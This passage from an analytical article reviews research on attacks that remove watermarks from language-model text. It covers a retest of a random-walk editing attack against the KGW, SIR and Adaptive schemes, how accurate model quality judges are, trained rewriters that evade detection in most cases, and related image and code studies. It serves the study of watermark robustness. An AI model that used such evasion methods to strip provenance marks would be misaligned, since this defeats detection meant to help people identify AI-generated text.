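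The retest used Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times the size of the one Zhang and colleagues had watermarked. The prompts were for stories, essays and news articles at ten levels of detail, from "Write a 500-word story" to a full plot outline. The model answered each prompt three times under each of three watermarks, which gave 270 texts. The watermarks were KGW, SIR and Adaptive. KGW is the green-list scheme. SIR chooses which tokens to favour from the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact words, so that rewording should damage the watermark less. Adaptive mainly marks tokens where the model has many likely options.

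They made seven kinds of edit. Two replaced single words, and a third used T5-XL to replace runs of six tokens, as in the original attack. A fourth used Llama-3.1-8B to paraphrase one sentence at a time. The other three worked on the whole document.

### Did the walk lose its starting point?

Since nobody can compute the mixing time for real text, Harel-Canada and colleagues checked whether the edited text still carried traces of the original. They took two answers to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them, and asked a language model which of the two the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could have done no better than chance. Each test covered about ten versions from one walk, and a single mistake by the model counted as failure.

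Llama-3.1-70B passed 4,502 of the 4,555 tests. GPT-4o passed 49 of the remaining 53, and o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, passed the last four. In a harder version with 500 sentence edits and very similar starting texts, o3-mini-high passed all 54 tests.

This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed. If a judge can always tell two walks apart, their distributions barely overlap, whereas after mixing they would be almost identical. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover attacks of this length.

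But a watermark can weaken well before the walk has mixed, as in the 200-bit illustration. The judge in these tests sees the original text and can identify an edited text's origin from one surviving detail. GPT-4o could not identify the origin of an essay on space exploration after 108 sentence edits, but any human reader could have done so from a passage on NASA's Artemis programme. Such a passage adds little to a count of green tokens. In the retest itself, 150 sentence edits never hid a text's origin, yet they removed one of the watermarks from 75 percent of texts.

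The traces would matter more for a watermark that hides its signal in a text's content. If such details survive hundreds of edits, the signal may survive too. The retest did not include such a scheme either.

### How well models judge quality

To test the quality oracle, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons of edited texts with their originals, after 1, 10 and 20 edits. Several of the authors made the comparisons themselves, without knowing which text had been edited. The team used 556 comparisons for training and 239 for testing.

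The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o trained on these comparisons, reached an F1 score of 77.4 percent. The abstract presents this figure as accuracy, but F1 is a different measure that balances false approvals against missed good texts. The human annotators rated about a quarter of the edits this judge approved as worse than the original. Many cases were close, since the annotators saw no difference in 103 of the 239 test comparisons.

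The attacks used a weaker judge, the reward model InternLM, because GPT-4o was too expensive to consult at every step. InternLM had an F1 score of 69.8 percent, and about a third of its approvals were wrong. The cutoff also let a text's score deviate from the original's by up to 0.46. Unwatermarked texts by GPT-4o scored 1.58 higher on average than those by Llama-3.1-70B, so this leeway was more than a quarter of the gap between two quite different models. The average score fell from 0.35 to 0.03 over the attacks, so the settings allowed some of the loss in quality. A stricter cutoff would have protected quality better but blocked more edits.

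Harel-Canada and colleagues argue that the judge's errors compound. If 70.9 percent of approvals are correct, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten steps is about 97 percent. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. A wrong approval also doesn't necessarily make the final text bad, because the judge compares each new version with the original, and a later edit can overwrite a poor one. Faults that the judge doesn't detect at any step are more worrying, since nothing stops them from accumulating.

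Scores on the short test were also a poor predictor of performance in a long attack. A trained version of Llama-3.1-70B had an F1 score of 76.9 percent, higher than InternLM's. But after 150 sentence edits, human readers found quality preserved in only 40 percent of the texts it had guided, compared with 48 percent for InternLM.

### How often the attack succeeded

An attack counted as successful if the final detection score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text. A detector with that threshold would wrongly flag about 2.3 percent of unwatermarked texts. Ten volunteers, mostly with a background in science or engineering, compared successfully attacked texts with the originals. They saw 289 attacked texts, at most 20 for each combination of watermark and edit, and judged 40 percent to be at least as good as the original.

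The published tables disagree about which results belong to KGW and which to SIR. The attack results label the scheme with an average starting score of 5.32 as SIR and the one with 0.28 as KGW. The statistics for texts before the attack reverse these labels and are almost certainly right. KGW's detector computes a z-score, which should have a standard deviation of about 1 on unmarked text. The standard deviation is 1.05 for the scheme that starts at 5.32 and 0.07 for the other. The higher-scoring scheme's detector also takes only 0.15 seconds per text, compared with 5.78 for the other, which fits KGW's simple count of green tokens.

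With the labels corrected, the results are as follows. Each cell gives the percentage of watermarks removed, then the estimate after human review.

| Edit | Steps | KGW (printed as SIR) | SIR (printed as KGW) | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1,000 | 58 → 3 | 20 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| Word where the model was unsure | 1,000 | 28 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Six-token span | 250 | 37 → 9 | 32 → 23 | 2 → 2 |
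| Sentence | 150 | 75 → 49 | 57 → 20 | 19 → 8 |
| Document, by a paraphrasing model | 100 | 46 → 14 | 44 → 18 | 45 → 18 |
| Document, regenerated | 100 | 14 → 13 | 9 → 4 | 1 → 1 |
| Sentence, then the rest adjusted to fit | 100 | 49 → 29 | 8 → 3 | 5 → 3 |

The headline averages weight all 21 pairings equally, including those that rarely worked. A real attacker would drop the weak methods. One who always edited sentences would have removed 50 percent of the watermarks, or 25 percent after review. Each edit took about a second, whereas the paraphrasing model took 213 seconds per step, or nearly six hours for a full attack.

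The best result after human review, 48.6 percent against KGW, is based on a sample of 20 texts, 13 of which were acceptable. Given the sampling error in that review alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 32 to 61 percent.

The review's standard was also demanding, because an attacked text failed whenever the reader preferred the original. If readers rarely declare a tie, an attacked text that is as good as the original still fails about half the time. Comparing two unattacked answers to the same prompt would have shown how much this affected the results.

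Still, the readers found faults. In one story "Emilie became Gil", and in one news article the climate summit took place in 2113. Small edits are prone to this kind of mistake because they can change a name in one paragraph but not in the next. Only 19 of the 289 judgments came with a comment, too few to show how common each fault was.

The Adaptive watermark resisted attack best, but a developer would hesitate to ship it because some of its texts were poor even before they were attacked. Its texts averaged 16 grammatical errors, against fewer than 4 in unmarked texts by the same model. A few very bad outputs raised the average, including one with more than 250 errors and capital letters scattered through its words.

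### The same edits in both papers

Both papers used T5-XL to replace six tokens at a time, so these results are the most comparable. The average KGW score fell from 6.24 to 1.63 in the original experiments and from 5.32 to 1.57 in the retest, so the attack left almost the same amount of watermark signal in both.

Zhang and colleagues reported that the average was below 1.645. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that 37 percent of texts were below 1.27, their threshold for KGW. Both statements could be true of the same set of texts.

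After each of the seven kinds of edit, the average KGW score in the retest was below 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. The robustness found in the retest therefore depends partly on a threshold low enough to produce more false positives than many users would accept.

The two papers disagree about how much the attack harms quality. GPT-4 found little difference between the original and attacked texts in the first experiments, while the volunteers in the retest accepted only 5 of the 20 KGW texts they reviewed after span edits. The measures err in opposite directions, since GPT-4's score ignored slight preferences and the volunteers' verdicts counted every one. The retest was also harder for T5, which had to edit longer texts from a model that wrote much better. Judging by the human readers, the original paper probably understated the damage to quality.

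### Attacks that do not use a random walk

Other attacks remove text watermarks far more reliably. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Diaa, Aremu and Lukas trained small open models to rewrite a text in a single pass. Their attacker knows how the watermark works but not the key. Training cost less than $10 in rented computing time.

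The rewriters escaped detection in at least 96 percent of cases against each of four watermarks, including the green-list scheme. When Diaa and colleagues trained a rewriter on one watermark and tested it on another, it still escaped detection at least 94 percent of the time. They also attacked Llama-3.1-70B, the model used in the retest, with a trained 7-billion-parameter rewriter, which escaped detection in 97 percent of cases.

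In that test, even ordinary paraphrasing evaded detection 62 percent of the time with a Llama-2-7B that had no extra training and 86 percent of the time with GPT-3.5, although the watermark was not one of the three in the retest. By contrast, most of the "regenerated" documents in the retest kept their watermark. Each regeneration step changed only about 138 words in texts of roughly 650, so the rewrite was much lighter than the name suggests.

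Diaa and colleagues' claims about quality call for some caution because they rest only on automatic measures. Their main judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the retest gives reason to doubt such judges. But their rewriter rewrites the whole text once, so it has fewer chances to change a name halfway through.

*WaterPark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), published in 2025 as *Watermark under Fire*, compared ten watermarks under twelve attacks, none of them a random walk. It recommends using paraphrase by a highly capable model to test a watermark's minimum robustness. SIR's designers had presented it as resistant to paraphrase, but it failed against heavy paraphrasing and against rewrites by GPT models. Unigram was more robust than the others.

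None of this supports the theorem's assumptions, because a paraphrase can succeed whether or not a random walk mixes. However, it undercuts the broader conclusion that Harel-Canada and colleagues draw. Their results show that one general-purpose attack is inefficient, but a single good rewrite may still remove a watermark that survives it.

Diaa and colleagues suggest that their attack transfers so well because all the watermarks they tested work at the level of tokens. Lukas calls watermarks immature rather than useless in *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, where two of the attack's three authors work. The article names signals hidden in a text's meaning as one direction for research.

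### How other researchers have used the result

Diaa and colleagues accept that strong watermarking is impossible under the theorem's conditions. They ask whether a watermark can withstand attackers with little computing power, and find that current ones cannot.

Gesny and Giboulot (2026) included the attack in a comparison of three image watermarks in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*. They found the original design slow and inefficient, so they rebuilt it. Their version passes the whole picture repeatedly through a neural network that compresses and reconstructs it, then adjusts the result patch by patch. It measures how much the pixels differ from the original instead of using a quality judge.

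They report far better results with much less computation. The attack was especially effective against Broken-Arrows, a scheme from 2008, because compression removes the frequencies that carry its signal. But the new version uses a pixel measure to keep the picture close to its starting point, which abandons the original's central idea that the attacker may move to any picture of equal quality. The experiment therefore tests a useful attack on images but doesn't test whether a random walk mixes.

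*Disappearing Ink* (2025), a study of watermarks for computer code, disputes the assumption that a quality oracle exists. To judge a program's quality, the oracle would have to decide whether the program does what the prompt specifies. No algorithm can decide this for every program, for the same reason that none can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so a universal quality oracle for code is impossible.

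The objection holds for a perfect oracle that works on all programs, but an attacker needs much less. Someone who hands in a programming assignment only has to pass the teacher's tests. An attacker who makes only changes known to preserve behaviour, such as renaming variables, needs no oracle to check them. The same study reports in its title that obfuscation, which makes code harder to read without changing what it does, breaks a common family of code watermarks.

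### Does progress in AI favour the attacker?

Edelman and colleagues predicted in 2023 that their assumptions would become more likely to hold as AI improved. In the talk *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Barak argues that a model that can write a good essay should also be able to grade one, because checking is easier than writing. The attacker can therefore use the watermarked model as the quality oracle by asking it for a grade.

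The retest supports this only weakly. When Llama-3.1-70B judged edits to its own texts, its F1 score ranged from 37 to 71 percent depending on how the question was asked. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo reached only 67 or 68 percent without special training. One reward model scored 94.3 on a general benchmark for such models, but its F1 score here was 26 percent. So neither a model's general ability nor its rank among reward models predicted how well it judged these edits.

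But those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the 77.4 percent measured then is not a lasting limit. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that cheap reasoning models might make good enough judges. They used one, o3-mini-high, to trace the origin of texts that had defeated GPT-4o, but did not try it as a judge of quality.

The evidence that better models help with editing is clearer. Diaa and colleagues compared rewriters with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones produced better text while evading detection at similar rates. But watermarked models improve too, and the editing model has to preserve the quality of text that it could not have written. The success of editing therefore depends on how far the attacker's model lags behind the developer's. The attacker can, however, use the developer's own model as the judge, so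 the judge improves with every release.

### When there is no watermark to remove

The attack loses its purpose if the attacker's model is almost as good as the watermarked one. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The green-list scheme and its relatives act while the model is choosing tokens, so a person who runs the model on their own hardware can leave the watermark out. Gesny and Giboulot similarly argue that a developer cannot rely on a watermark added after an image is generated if users run the generator themselves.

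The watermarked models were Llama-2-7B in the original paper and Llama-3.1-70B in the retest. Both are open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware could get unmarked text of the same quality from them without any attack. The researchers used them as stand-ins for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

Removing the watermark is therefore worthwhile only for a user who needs better text than open models can write and has an open model good enough to edit that text without spoiling it. A student who just wants to pass, or a spammer who needs fluent English, may already be satisfied with an open model, in which case it doesn't matter to them how well a stronger model's watermark resists attack. Someone who needs the best available model for a long, difficult document still has a reason to attack the watermark, but such a document is also the hardest to edit without introducing mistakes.
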